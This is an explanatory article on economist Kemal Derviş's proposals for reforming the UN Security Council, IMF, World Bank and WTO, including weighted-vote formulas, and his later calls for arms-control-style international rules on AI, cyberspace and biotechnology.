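# Kemal Derviş on the multilateral governance of technology and the world economy

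## Who was Kemal Derviş, and why did Derviş want stronger global institutions?

Kemal Derviş (1949–2023) was a Turkish economist and politician who wrote for about two decades about multilateralism, cooperation among many states under shared rules. He thought that the world economy had outgrown the institutions that govern it, and that reforms would last only if governments and ordinary citizens accepted those institutions' right to make decisions. He made this argument in a 2005 book, and from 2018 he applied it to artificial intelligence and other new technology.

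Much of Derviş's argument for stronger global institutions came out of his career. He joined the World Bank in 1977 according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2023), or in 1978 according to Brookings' *In memory of Kemal Derviş, 1949-2023* (2023). He left in early 2001 to become Turkey's economy minister during the worst economic crisis in the country's modern history (Local 10, *Former UNDP chief and Turkish minister dies at 74*, 2023), and held that post until 2002. He headed UNDP from 2005 to 2009, then ran the global economy programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from April 2009 to November 2017, and continued to write for Brookings afterwards. He died on 7 May 2023 according to Brookings and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Kemal Dervis ’73*, or on 8 May according to UNDP.

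The move from the Bank to the ministry mattered most. In *A Better Globalization*, written in cooperation with the researcher Ceren Özer, Derviş (2005) recalled that his years at the Bank had repeatedly taught him that "technical knowledge without political legitimacy can only achieve limited results". Legitimacy, a word he returned to for the rest of his career, means that governments and citizens accept an institution's right to decide. In 2001 he negotiated with the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on behalf of Turkey, which badly needed their money.

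### How the main institutions decide

Six bodies come up again and again in his work.

| Body | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Deals with disputes between states and threats to peace; can impose sanctions or authorise force | Fifteen members vote, but the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China can each veto |
| IMF | Lends to countries in financial crisis, on conditions about their economic policy | Weighted votes, mostly by economic size |
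| World Bank | Lends for development | Weighted votes, mostly by each country's share of the capital |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Keeps the rules of world trade | Consensus, so any member can block |
| G-7 | Lets seven rich democracies coordinate policy | Consensus, without formal votes |
| G-20 | Does the same for a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil | Consensus, without formal votes |

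Governments designed the IMF and the World Bank at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, so the two are known as the Bretton Woods institutions. The UN Charter came a year later, through separate negotiations. When UN officials tried to bring the two lenders under UN coordination, the lenders' representatives resisted, fearing that political influence would hurt their credit on Wall Street. The agreement of 1947, as Derviş tells it, obliged them only to give "due consideration" to UN recommendations, and security and economics have been managed separately ever since.

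The veto in the Security Council quickly became a tool of the Cold War. The Soviet Union used it 114 times between 1945 and 1975, more than half of them against membership applications. The United States did not use it between 1946 and 1965, then used it 12 times between 1966 and 1975.

Under weighted voting, a country's share of the votes depends on measures such as its GDP. Derviş and the economist José Antonio Ocampo explain how this works at the IMF in a chapter for a collection by Coulibaly and Derviş (2022), *Essays on a 21st Century Multilateralism That Works for All*. Every IMF member gets the same number of "basic votes", but these make up only about 5.5 percent of the total. The rest depend on a country's quota, its financial stake in the Fund. A formula based on GDP, openness to trade and financial flows, and currency reserves guides the quotas, and governments then negotiate adjustments.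 The quota also determines how much a country pays in and how much it can borrow, so Derviş and Ocampo describe the IMF as mostly a one-dollar-one-vote body. Some crucial decisions need a supermajority of 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 percent, can block them alone.

Countries' voting weights had drifted far from their shares of the world economy. According to Derviş and Ocampo, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands together held almost 5 percent of the votes with 2.5 percent of world GDP, while China held a little over 6 percent of the votes with 18.1 percent of GDP. The formula does not directly include population. Sub-Saharan Africa, with close to 15 percent of the world's people, had less than 4 percent of the votes.

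The WTO is formally more equal, since any member can block a decision, but in practice only small states come under heavy pressure when they try. India held up an agreement on customs procedures in 2014 and lifted its objection some months later. The United States refused to accept new members of the WTO's appeal body, which could no longer function by December 2019.

Coulibaly and Derviş call cooperation "formal" when an organisation with a founding charter supports it. The G-7 and G-20 are informal. They have no charter, they chose their own members, and they rely on formal institutions to carry out much of what they agree on.

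### The 2005 diagnosis

Besides objecting to unfair vote shares, Derviş argued in 2005 that the spread of trade, finance and production across borders had made national governments' policy tools less effective. It also meant that a policy mistake in one large economy could put people out of work in countries that had no say in it. In the book's opening chapter, *The End and the New Beginning of History* (2005), he compared governments fine-tuning the income tax to a person who is unhappy in work, health and love and decides on a Sunday morning to fix up the basement.

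Derviş's best example is SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. It spread easily, but its incubation period was short, so doctors could isolate patients in time. Derviş asked what would have happened if the incubation period had been two months instead of two weeks. The disease would have spread around the world before anyone knew to look for it, and a government that was slow to report its first cases would have harmed people in other countries. Preventing such outbreaks in time requires international action.

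If national policy becomes less effective, decisions move to bodies above the state. By 2005, the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO, or governments working within their frameworks, already made the most important economic decisions. In an emerging economy, the conditions on an IMF loan might shape the national budget more than parliament did.

Derviş's chapter traces how legitimacy came to rest, over some two centuries, on the consent of citizens in free and competitive elections. He thought legitimacy also requires the losers to share enough ground with the winners to live with the result. Much of the French right rejected the left's election victory in 1936. But Al Gore's supporters accepted defeat in 2000 although Gore had won more votes than George W. Bush, and Germans accepted a result in 2002 that was decided by some 8,000 votes out of 48 million. Derviş attributed the difference to what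 he called the "social-liberal synthesis", a broad agreement on markets combined with a strong welfare state. He saw no such agreement between countries, and no elections there either, although power had crossed national borders.

People resist decisions they regard as illegitimate, or quietly fail to carry them out. During South Korea's crisis of 1997, a television station broadcast a programme about "IMF orphans", children in state orphanages whose parents had killed themselves or abandoned them. Governments in emerging economies blamed the IMF for policies they had agreed to and would not defend at home. Derviş concluded that the IMF's lack of legitimacy was a major obstacle to its programmes, whatever their content, because a programme needs somebody inside the country who is committed to it. He thought the G-7 made the problem worse, because few people elsewhere would accept an economic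 system that seemed to be run by the finance ministers and central bankers of seven self-appointed rich countries.

A similar problem arose in security. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the United States announced that it would act with or without the Security Council. Before weapons inspections had finished, France announced that it would veto a resolution authorising war even if most of the Council wanted one. Derviş considered the French position legal and the American one arguably illegal, but he called both unilateral. A decision could be lawful under a rule from 1945 without anyone feeling bound by it.

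The strength of the link between legitimacy and results is uncertain. The Korean programme is good evidence of resentment, but it does not establish whether resentment made the economic measures fail. Derviş negotiated Turkey's rescue with an IMF whose voting rules were still lopsided, yet Local 10 describes the three-year recovery plan as successful. One reading, which fits his emphasis on ownership, is that a credible minister at home can make up for some of the legitimacy the Fund lacks abroad. In that case, the Fund's legitimacy makes programmes easier to carry out but is not strictly necessary for any one of them. Derviş still considered the general problem serious enough to propose new voting rules and a new UN council for economic affairs.

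### Why states cooperate at all

Derviş gave his fullest explanation of why a government would want strong global institutions in *Multilateralism*, a Brookings essay of November 2020. He started with two practical reasons, both of which he called "utilitarian", and then added an ethical one.

Derviş's practical reasons were spillovers and global public goods. A spillover is an effect of one country's policy on other countries. Derviş expected governments to subsidise and protect their industries more after the COVID-19 pandemic, and he thought that many would have good grounds to. The danger was that countries would retaliate against each other's measures until all of them were worse off. He therefore wanted rules to limit the harm, and he thought the need for them grew as globalisation retreated. The economists Dani Rodrik and Stephen Walt use the term "beggar-thy-neighbour" only for policies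 that benefit a country to the extent that others lose, but Derviş applied it to any policy with significant negative spillovers. Under his broader definition, far more of what a government does at home becomes other governments' business.

A global public good, such as a stable climate, is a benefit that every country can enjoy without using it up. Providing one is usually hard because of free riding, since a country that does nothing still benefits from what the others provide. Derviş considered rules against harmful spillovers to be public goods too. Agreeing on a rule costs little apart from monitoring and enforcement, whereas cutting emissions is expensive and countries have to divide the cost.

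Both reasons applied during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *What COVID-19 means for international cooperation*, Dervis and Strauss (2020) described the world economy as a network with a few large hubs, such as the United States for finance and China for manufacturing. Such a network is efficient, but a shock to one hub can reach everyone within weeks. They proposed "circuit-breakers", under which governments would agree in advance on early-warning systems, thresholds for action, and temporary limits on travel and trade once an outbreak crossed those thresholds.

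How many countries have to take part depends on the kind of good. Climate protection is an aggregate-effort good, one whose supply is the sum of all contributions. In another chapter of the 2022 collection, Amar Bhattacharya and Derviş put the rich countries' share of carbon emissions at a little under 30 percent and China's at close to 30 percent, with the rest coming from all other developing countries. Cuts by the rich countries and China would therefore not be enough, but many different divisions of the work would do, and the poorest countries emit too little to change the total. (The two authors still wanted every country in, partly because nobody can say exactly where "small" ends and partly because polluting production can move to wherever the limits do not apply.)

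Protection against infectious disease is a weakest-link good, meaning that one country's failure can destroy it. If one government hides an outbreak, good reporting by all the others may not protect them. Derviş and the political scientist Nathalie Tocci put preventing nuclear proliferation in the same category and argued that democracies have to work with autocracies to provide such goods.

### Interests and values

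Coulibaly and Derviş assume that values influence governments alongside interests. They reject the standard objection, made by realists, that states act only on what they take to be their national interest, whatever they say in public. On the realist view, talk of shared values has no effect on what states do, and the only question is how to reconcile their interests.

Derviş's case does not depend on winning that argument, because his points about spillovers and public goods apply even to a purely selfish state. A realist can accept them and support a pandemic treaty. Derviş pointed out that both liberal and authoritarian governments had cooperated in many fields because it was in their interest.

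According to Derviş, values make agreements easier to reach and more stable. Most deals require somebody to give up a little more than a strict calculation would justify. If every government insisted on coming out ahead on every clause, few negotiations would end. His main example was the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 broad aims, such as ending poverty and hunger, that all UN members adopted in 2015. He acknowledged that they could all agree because the goals leave out free speech and competitive elections and cover the values that democracies and autocracies already had in common.

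This is the weaker half of the case, and some of the counter-evidence is in Derviş's own work. His 2005 book lists agreements with great moral appeal that the United States stayed out of, including the landmine ban, which 136 countries had ratified, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which negotiators had softened to suit American concerns. Bhattacharya and Derviş also raise a theoretical worry, which they took from the economist Kaushik Basu. Basu constructed a game in which some players become more altruistic, the others expect this and exploit it, and the outcome is worse than if everyone had stayed selfish. He chose the numbers to produce that result, so the game shows only that it is possible, but that is enough to rule out the assumption that more altruism always helps.

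Bhattacharya and Derviş wanted institutions to protect goodwill between governments. Governments that expect to meet in the same institution year after year have less to gain from cheating, because the others can respond next time. Voters seem to think similarly. Derviş cited a survey in which most Americans favoured an extra $101 billion a year in foreign aid for the development goals if other donor countries made similar efforts. That condition is hard to meet unless somebody checks what the others are doing, which is why they considered the 2021 Glasgow climate conference's decision to review national pledges more often so important.

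## How would Derviş have shared out power in the world economy?

In 2005, Derviş proposed rebuilding the UN Security Council, creating a second council beside it for economic and social affairs, lending long-term to middle-income countries with heavy debts, giving the poorest countries much more aid, and changing how the WTO negotiates. The two councils matter most, because he expected the economic one to raise the aid money and relieve some of the burden on trade talks. In both councils, a formula would give every country a share of the votes, and large majorities would replace the veto.

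### A Security Council without vetoes

The new Security Council would have 14 members. The United States, the European Union, Japan, China, India and Russia would have permanent seats. All other countries would belong to five regional constituencies, which together would elect eight members every two years. Derviş pointed out that such a system had worked at the IMF and the World Bank, where most countries already share a board seat with others.

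Four things would determine a country's weight: its shares of world population, of world GDP, of contributions to global public goods, and of military capability. In his worked example, Derviş counted them equally. He used payments to the UN's regular budget as a rough measure of contributions, and military spending as a rough measure of capability:

vote share = (population + GDP + contributions + military capability) ÷ 4

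India had 16.9 percent of the world's people, 1.5 percent of its GDP, 0.4 percent of UN budget payments and 1.8 percent of military spending. These shares would give it 5.2 percent of the votes. The United States had 4.7 percent of the people, 26.7 percent of GDP, 22 percent of UN budget payments and 39.6 percent of military spending, which would give it 23.2 percent of the votes. The UN would recalculate the weights every five years.

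The table shows Derviş's published results for both councils, in percent. The EU figures include Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey, then candidates for membership.

| Member or constituency | Seats | World population | Security Council votes | UNESC votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 25.7 |
| United States | 1 | 4.7 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| Japan | 1 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| China | 1 | 20.9 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
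| India | 1 | 16.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Russia | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Other Asia | 2 | 17.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Latin America, Caribbean and Canada | 2 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Africa (outside the Arab League) | 2 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Arab League | 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Other Europe | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

An elected member would vote on behalf of its region. In Derviş's example, Indonesia wins 50 percent of the vote in "Other Asia", Thailand 30 percent and New Zealand 20 percent. Indonesia and Thailand take the region's two seats and divide New Zealand's votes in proportion to their own, so Indonesia holds 62.5 percent of the region's weight and Thailand 37.5 percent. On the 2005 figures, Indonesia would cast 5.6 percent of all votes in the Council, more than India and over three times Russia's share.

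Cross-border military intervention would need four-fifths of the weighted votes. Sanctions, the settlement of disputes and recommendations to admit new UN members would need three-fifths. The United States could block a four-fifths decision alone, because it has more than the required 20 percent of the votes. Blocking a three-fifths decision takes more than 40 percent, so the United States would need allies with about 17 percent. The EU would be enough, bringing the total to 49.2 percent, but Japan would bring it only to 34.1 percent.

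Derviş thought no system had a chance of being accepted unless the United States could block the use of force. Under his proposal, the EU could block it too. Russia and China together would have 9.1 percent of the votes, so they could not have stopped the Council from authorising the intervention in Kosovo in 1999.

The United States, the EU and Japan together hold just over 60 percent of the votes, although they had only about 16 percent of the world's people. Under the three-fifths rule, they could therefore impose sanctions against the wishes of everyone else, which is a serious weakness in a plan meant to make the Council more legitimate. Derviş cited this coalition as an example of how the Council could have acted in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The four-fifths rule for approving force is much more demanding. Derviş suggested that the same three could have won approval for force in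 the Balkans with the votes of Other Asia, Latin America and the Arab League. On the unrounded figures, that coalition clears the threshold by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Almost 10 of the United States' 23 percentage points come from military spending. Derviş acknowledged the objection that this rewards countries for arming themselves. He answered that a security council has to reflect who can project force, and he hoped the measure would come to reflect what countries could contribute to peacekeeping.

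He also calculated vote shares adjusted for political rights, using ratings from the American organisation Freedom House. China's share would fall from 7.5 to 2.9 percent and the Arab League's from 3.4 to 1.6 percent, while the American share would rise to 26.9 percent. Derviş considered such an adjustment premature because the established democracies had ruled colonies and later supported dictatorships. He thought they would have to behave consistently for some time before they could hold others to this standard.

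With the single EU seat, France and Britain would lose their individual vetoes, and EU members would have to settle their common vote by majority. But the draft EU constitution of the time kept unanimity for foreign policy. Under that rule one member could force the whole EU to abstain, and without the EU's 26 percent no decision could reach four-fifths, so Malta alone could have blocked a military intervention. Derviş saw that unanimity would be absurd here, and suggested treating the EU like the other constituencies if its members could not agree on majority voting.

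To make the change easier to accept, the five vetoes could stay in place for perhaps a decade, at least for the most critical decisions. For about 20 years, each of the five veto holders would also get 2 percent of the votes, and the formula would divide the remaining 90 percent. This would help Russia most, roughly doubling its share to 3.4 percent. The United States would drop slightly, to 22.9 percent, because it would lose more from the formula dividing fewer votes than the 2 points it gained.

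### An economic council to guide the IMF, World Bank and WTO

Derviş called the second council the UN Economic and Social Security Council, or UNESC. It would have the same seats and constituencies as the Security Council, but its formula would leave out military capability and average the other three measures. He wanted two councils because a country's proper weight in economic matters may differ from its weight in security. Governments could create the UNESC first, without settling the argument over the veto.

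Without the military measure, the American share falls to 17.8 percent. Derviş proposed supermajorities for the UNESC without setting separate thresholds. If the UNESC used the four-fifths rule, the United States could no longer block a decision alone, but the EU could. The American share would be about the same as at the IMF, where close to 17 percent was enough to block major decisions because they required an 85 percent majority.

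The voting threshold can determine whether a measure takes effect. By 2003, IMF members with 76 percent of the votes had accepted a special issue of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund creates and distributes to its members, but the measure needed 85 percent. That support would also have fallen short of a four-fifths threshold, but would have easily met a three-fifths one.

The UNESC would oversee the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and UN agencies such as the International Labour Organization (ILO). It would set broad strategy, evaluate results, help raise money and appoint the heads of all these bodies, but it would not run them. The boards of the IMF and the World Bank would still approve loans under their own voting rules, although Derviş wanted to give developing countries more votes there too. If two agencies' work overlapped, the UNESC could suggest which should take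 the lead, for example the ILO rather than the WTO on labour standards. Derviş wanted the UNESC's members to be former ministers or leading figures from business, universities or civil society, rather than countries' UN ambassadors.

The power to appoint matters because, by custom, an American runs the World Bank and a European runs the IMF. Derviş used an example from Turkey to show the damage this custom does. In early 2003 the Turkish government cut income support for farmers to meet its budget target. The IMF accepted the cut, but the World Bank's director for Turkey publicly objected that it broke a promise to poor farmers. Turkey was then deciding whether to join the American-led coalition against Iraq. Hardly anyone discussed farm policy, and several newspaper columnists concluded that the IMF's European head wanted to free Turkey from dependence on American money, while the World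 Bank's American president wanted to keep it dependent.

An open search for candidates might calm such suspicions, but the UNESC would shift power less than its name suggests. Derviş complained that officials from the G-7 countries often settled IMF and World Bank business by conference call, which made the board meetings formalities. Yet he accepted that the big players would keep a dominant vote in the UNESC. The United States, the EU and Japan would hold 56 percent of the votes, enough to carry any decision that needs only a simple majority. The poorest region, Africa outside the Arab League, would gain a hearing but little power to decide. It has 10.3 percent of the world's people but would get 4 percent of the votes, because two-thirds of the formula measures money.

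### Debt, aid and trade

The other three proposals would use this structure to change what the institutions do.

A Stability and Growth Facility would help heavily indebted middle-income countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey. Public debt in emerging economies had more than doubled in three decades, reaching about 70 percent of GDP by the end of the 1990s, and existing IMF facilities mainly helped countries already in crisis. Under the new facility, the IMF and the World Bank would lend earlier, over several years and at moderate interest, to countries with reasonably sound policies. They would pay the money out in stages, since a government that received a large payment at the start might be tempted to take risks or abandon its programme.

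Derviş wanted the poorest countries to get $30 billion a year on top of existing promises. The money could come from a modest international tax, on carbon or weapons for instance, or from a new issue of special drawing rights. He wanted tougher conditions as well, covering health, education and the quality of government. He thought people would accept them more readily from institutions they regarded as fair. He also proposed that professionals recruited from the poorest countries make up at least 20 percent of the IMF and World Bank staff working there.

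Derviş would have kept consensus decision-making at the WTO. But with almost 150 members, much of the bargaining had moved to small, private "green room" meetings led by the biggest countries. He wanted published criteria for who could attend, based on regional balance, volume of trade and how much a country had at stake in the issue. The UNESC would help negotiate labour and environmental standards outside the trade talks and help find money for low-income groups that lost from freer trade.

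### The narrower plan of 2022

Seventeen years later, in the chapter he and Ocampo wrote for his collection with Coulibaly, Derviş no longer proposed replacing the veto with a formula. He and Ocampo proposed no change to the rule of one country, one vote in most of the UN system. They thought the UN had gained acceptance by other means, including its work with more than 3,000 civil society organisations. They considered change much more urgent in the Security Council, the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO.

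For the Security Council, they proposed a few new permanent members without a veto, chosen by population, GDP and contributions to the UN. India would certainly qualify, and perhaps Japan and Brazil. France would keep its seat but vote on behalf of the EU. The five existing vetoes would remain, but two-thirds of member countries could override one if together they had at least two-thirds of the world's population.

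Derviş had himself criticised part of this plan in 2005, when he warned that permanent members without a veto could make the Council less legitimate, because countries of similar importance would have unequal power. The override partly addresses that objection, since a veto would no longer be final.

Any 65 of the UN's 193 members could block an override of a veto, as could any group of countries with more than a third of the world's population. India had 17.5 percent of that population and China about the same, so together they could protect any veto, including a Russian or American one, by withholding their support. Either alone would need partners with roughly another 16 percent.

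The rich countries would be in a much weaker position. According to Coulibaly and Derviş, the advanced economies together had less than 15 percent of the world's people. Even with all their support, the United States could not block an override on population and would need 65 governments on its side. Under the 2005 design, the United States could by itself block a military intervention, so it would give up more power under the later plan, even though that plan changes fewer rules.

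At the IMF, the main problem was still the gap between votes and economic size. China had a little over 6 percent of the votes, not much more than four small European states combined. India had 2.75 percent, not far below its 3.1 percent share of world GDP, so its complaint rests mainly on population, which the IMF's formula leaves out.

The 85 percent rule makes any correction difficult, because it gives a veto to a country with 15 percent of the votes. Derviş and Ocampo estimated that a deal in line with economic reality would about double China's share, mostly at Western Europe's expense, and that growth would then bring China to 15 percent. Counting population would get it there sooner. For example, a simple average of population and GDP shares would give India about 10 percent of the votes and China almost 18 percent. Derviş and Ocampo considered such a deal politically impossible while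 China and the West were rivals. They also called the existing shares a possible "time-bomb", because the dispute could split the world further and weaken the IMF's global role.

### Could it happen?

Every version of the plan needs the consent of the countries that would lose power under it. All five permanent members of the Security Council would have to agree to limits on their vetoes, and Derviş and Ocampo conceded that such agreement might be unattainable. At the IMF, governments negotiated new shares in 2010, but some parliaments, notably the US Congress, were slow to approve them.

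Earlier attempts to create an economic security council failed. The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group, proposed one in 1995. A UN panel under the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo endorsed the idea, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported it in speeches and articles. Derviş thought that earlier proposals had not explained what the council would do or how it would fit with the boards of the IMF and the World Bank, so he went into much more detail, but his proposal did not lead to a council either. Kofi Annan, UN Secretary-General until 2006, also tried and failed to reform the Security Council.

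Derviş underestimated how long the old arrangements would last. In a footnote to the 2005 book, he wrote that any reasonable panel of experts would expect Britain and France to have lost their vetoes by 2020.

Derviş was more cautious by 2018, when he compared the major powers' population, GDP and military spending in 1990 and 2017 in Brookings' *Can multilateralism survive?*. China's share of world GDP had risen from 1.7 to 15 percent, and its share of military spending from 1.6 to 13.8 percent. India's shares had grown too, but only to 3.3 and 3.6 percent. Russia had about 2 percent of the world's population and GDP, though it also had nuclear weapons. He concluded that the world was close to bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead. The EU could be a third power if it acted as one, and India might later become a fourth. He thought that even preserving the existing system of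 global governance would be impossible without American support.

Such a formula can also change the balance of power quickly. If the 2005 formula is updated with China's 2017 shares of GDP and military spending, and its other two shares stay the same, China's vote in the Security Council rises from 7.5 to about 13 percent. It would then need allies with only about 7 percent of the vote to block a military intervention. Derviş saw regular updating as a strength, because the UN's founders had frozen the power relations of 1945. But a government that expects its country's share to fall has good reason to reject such a formula.

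Derviş answered the charge of utopianism by arguing that reformers should "continually widen the limits of the possible". He wanted them to have an ambitious design in mind and move towards it in steps, which is why he offered long transitions. He also thought the United States had a practical reason to agree. In 2005 it was carrying most of the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he argued that other countries would not share the burden unless they had a say in the decisions.

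Some gradual change followed. In 2008, governments increased the equal "basic votes" at the IMF and gave Africa an additional seat on the World Bank's board. Unlike the larger changes, these steps did not take a veto away from any country.

By late 2026, governments were still arguing about both institutions. The IMF was exploring a new quota formula that could raise the share of countries such as Ethiopia, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. A month earlier, finance ministers and central bankers from the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had called for a stronger voice for emerging economies at the IMF and the World Bank, as Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026)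 reported.

The Security Council still had 15 members in September 2026, and the same five countries, including Britain and France, still had vetoes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes critics' complaints that the Security Council is paralysed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. More meetings on reform were due in December. Russia supported new seats for Asia and Africa but opposed any more for the West, according to Севрюк and Костина (2026) in *Масса вето*, in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

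India, the strongest candidate under the 2022 plan, rejected the terms that Derviş and Ocampo had suggested. In October 2026 its ambassador to the UN insisted that all permanent members of a reformed Council should have vetoes, and India argued that members without one would be second-class (The New Indian Express, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’*, 2026). The ambassador also complained that a handful of countries had damaged the Council's credibility by their use of the veto (Deccan Chronicle, *India Calls for UNSC Reforms, Says Veto Power Must Extend to All*, 2026). Derviş shared both concerns in 2005, but he did not think more vetoes were the answer. Each new veto would make deadlock more likely, and permanent seats for Germany, Japan and India would not have helped over Kosovo, where a single veto was enough to stop the Council.

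## What international rules did Derviş want for artificial intelligence and other new technology?

From 2018, Derviş called for worldwide agreements to stop countries from turning artificial intelligence (AI), cyberspace and biotechnology into weapons. He compared these agreements to arms control treaties. By 2022 he was distinguishing them from the rules for ordinary business in the same technologies, such as rules on privacy. He never drafted a treaty, and most of his proposals take up a sentence or two in essays on wider subjects. He wrote more about why rules were needed, and his reasons were largely economic.

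### Scale, hubs and retaliation

In his November 2020 essay on multilateralism, Derviş named two features of digital technology that push governments to intervene. The first is economies of scale. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer, and smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The second is a tendency to form networks with a few hubs, where whoever controls a hub has power over everyone who depends on it.

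Derviş drew on *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in discussing hubs. The term describes a state using its authority over a network's hubs to coerce other countries that depend on the network. Companies usually build the hubs for commercial reasons. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, and dealing with one intermediary is cheaper than dealing with hundreds of partners. Once a hub exists, it is hard to displace. A competitor to Facebook, for example, needs both a better product and a way to get large numbers of people to switch at the same time.

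Farrell and Newman write that a state can use a hub to read the information that passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or to cut off an opponent, the "chokepoint effect". Governments have done both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that were funding terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

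A government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman therefore expected that the United States could gather intelligence through the internet but could not shut other countries out of it, because no American institution had the power to order that.

A government that depends on a foreign hub has good reason to subsidise a domestic alternative or keep the foreign supplier out. But such measures hurt companies abroad, whose governments may respond with similar measures. In his June 2020 Project Syndicate column, *Less globalization, more multilateralism*, Derviş gave the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The United States had cited national security to keep Huawei out of the American market and restrict its access to American technology. Many other governments were examining foreign investments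 more strictly and counting more industries as strategic. Derviş's rules against harmful spillovers were also meant to reduce the risk of what he later called "technological wars".

Farrell and Newman argued that hubs confer lasting power. They were disagreeing with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several hubs to compete and the imbalances to shrink over time. Nye also thought that states with entangled systems are less likely to attack each other, because an attack would also hurt the attacker. If Keohane and Nye are right, Derviş's rules are less urgent.

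If Farrell and Newman are right, the rules are more urgent but also harder to get, because countries that control hubs would have to give up some freedom in using them. Derviş's warning that retaliation leaves everyone worse off applies best to countries that can retaliate, as the United States and China could because each was itself a hub. A small country without a hub needs the rules most but has the least to offer in exchange.

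### The proposals from 2018 to 2022

Derviş made his first proposals in *A fragmented multilateralism?*, a September 2018 column for Project Syndicate. He wrote that the world already had a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and would soon need one to limit the use of AI-controlled robot soldiers. He also wanted global action on cybersecurity and global restraints on genetic engineering. He wrote that the use of AI in general would require "a new global ethics", but did not explain what this would contain.

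Others had already proposed a treaty on such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that 22 countries and more than 60 non-governmental organisations had endorsed a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons by March 2018. This went further than Derviş's proposal to limit robot soldiers. Human Rights Watch also reported that almost every government that spoke at UN talks the following month stressed the need for human control over the use of force.

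In June 2020 he extended the idea to cyberspace, data governance, AI and bioengineering, arguing that countries should develop "what are essentially 'arms-control treaties'" for these fields. The treaties should prevent a race to weaponise the technologies while still encouraging useful innovation. Data governance fits the list less well than the others, since a rule about what companies may do with customer records does not limit a weapon. The panopticon effect helps explain its inclusion, because a government that can read another country's data has a military advantage.

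In the November essay, Derviş placed rules on cyberwarfare, biotechnology and AI alongside those on nuclear weapons. He also worried that a country might use nuclear weapons because it had misjudged an opponent's intentions.

Other specialists shared some of this concern. In *Global governance after COVID-19*, Derviş and Strauss (2021) surveyed 250 experts on international cooperation, most of them at think tanks and universities. Asked to choose the three biggest challenges from a list of seven, 47 percent included the failure to keep pace with new technologies such as AI, which ranked third behind harmful spillovers and a lack of funding. Derviş and Strauss did not try to draw a representative sample, and their question did not cover what the rules should be.

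The most important refinement came in 2022, when Coulibaly and Derviş distinguished two objectives for regulating new technology. One was to make markets work efficiently and fairly, and the other was to define aggression and limit weapons. They thought global market rules would be most efficient, but that groups of countries with different values could have different ones. They thought weapons rules had to aim to be global.

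An agreement among democracies alone does little about the weapons they fear most. If they agreed not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, a rival could still attack them, and they would probably keep similar weapons to deter it. Coulibaly and Derviş pointed out that arms control during the Cold War had required cooperation between democracies and autocracies, and that both sides had an interest in avoiding massive mutual damage. They thought some new weapons could become as destructive as nuclear ones. In another chapter of their collection, Coulibaly and Elizabeth Sidiropoulos also treat preventing some such weapons as a weakest-link good, meaning that a single country's failure can undo it.

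Many technologies raise both market and security questions. A safety standard for laboratories that make synthetic DNA is a market rule because it affects the cost of medical research, but it may also keep a dangerous virout out of terrorists' hands. In their own chapter, Derviş and Tocci list preventing bioterrorism among the tasks that need every country, and regulating biotechnology among those best left mostly to groups of like-minded countries. They do not explain which approach should apply to a rule like this one.

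### A role for the Security Council

Coulibaly and Derviş also suggested a way to act without a new treaty. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force. They argued that the chapter's reference to "security" could cover cybersecurity, the use of AI and safeguards for biotechnology.

This would have a large practical advantage, because Council decisions under Chapter VII bind all UN members, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Council set a precedent in 2004, when it used Chapter VII in Resolution 1540 to require every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pauwels's *How Can Multilateralism Survive the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a problem that a similar resolution on AI could address, which is that these technologies are increasingly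 beyond the control of states and available to many kinds of users.

Resolution 1540 restricted groups that were not represented on the Security Council. A resolution limiting what governments do with AI would restrict the Council's permanent members, and each of them can veto it. In 2018, Human Rights Watch named six major military powers that were investing in weapons with less and less human control. Four of them (the United States, China, Russia and Britain) have a veto. The veto override that Derviş and Ocampo proposed in the same collection would help, but the veto holders would first have to accept it.

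Giving the Council power over AI before reforming it would also conflict somewhat with Derviş's views on legitimacy. He and Ocampo described the Council as the part of the UN that people consider least legitimate, and many governments already resent its decisions.

### How well does the comparison with arms control work?

Nuclear arms control depends on being able to count weapons. Missile silos, bombers and submarines are large and expensive, satellites can photograph many of them, and inspectors can visit the rest. AI, by contrast, is "essentially software", according to an article on Brewminate, and anyone with access to a program can copy it in minutes. A killer robot is a collection of technologies. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval.

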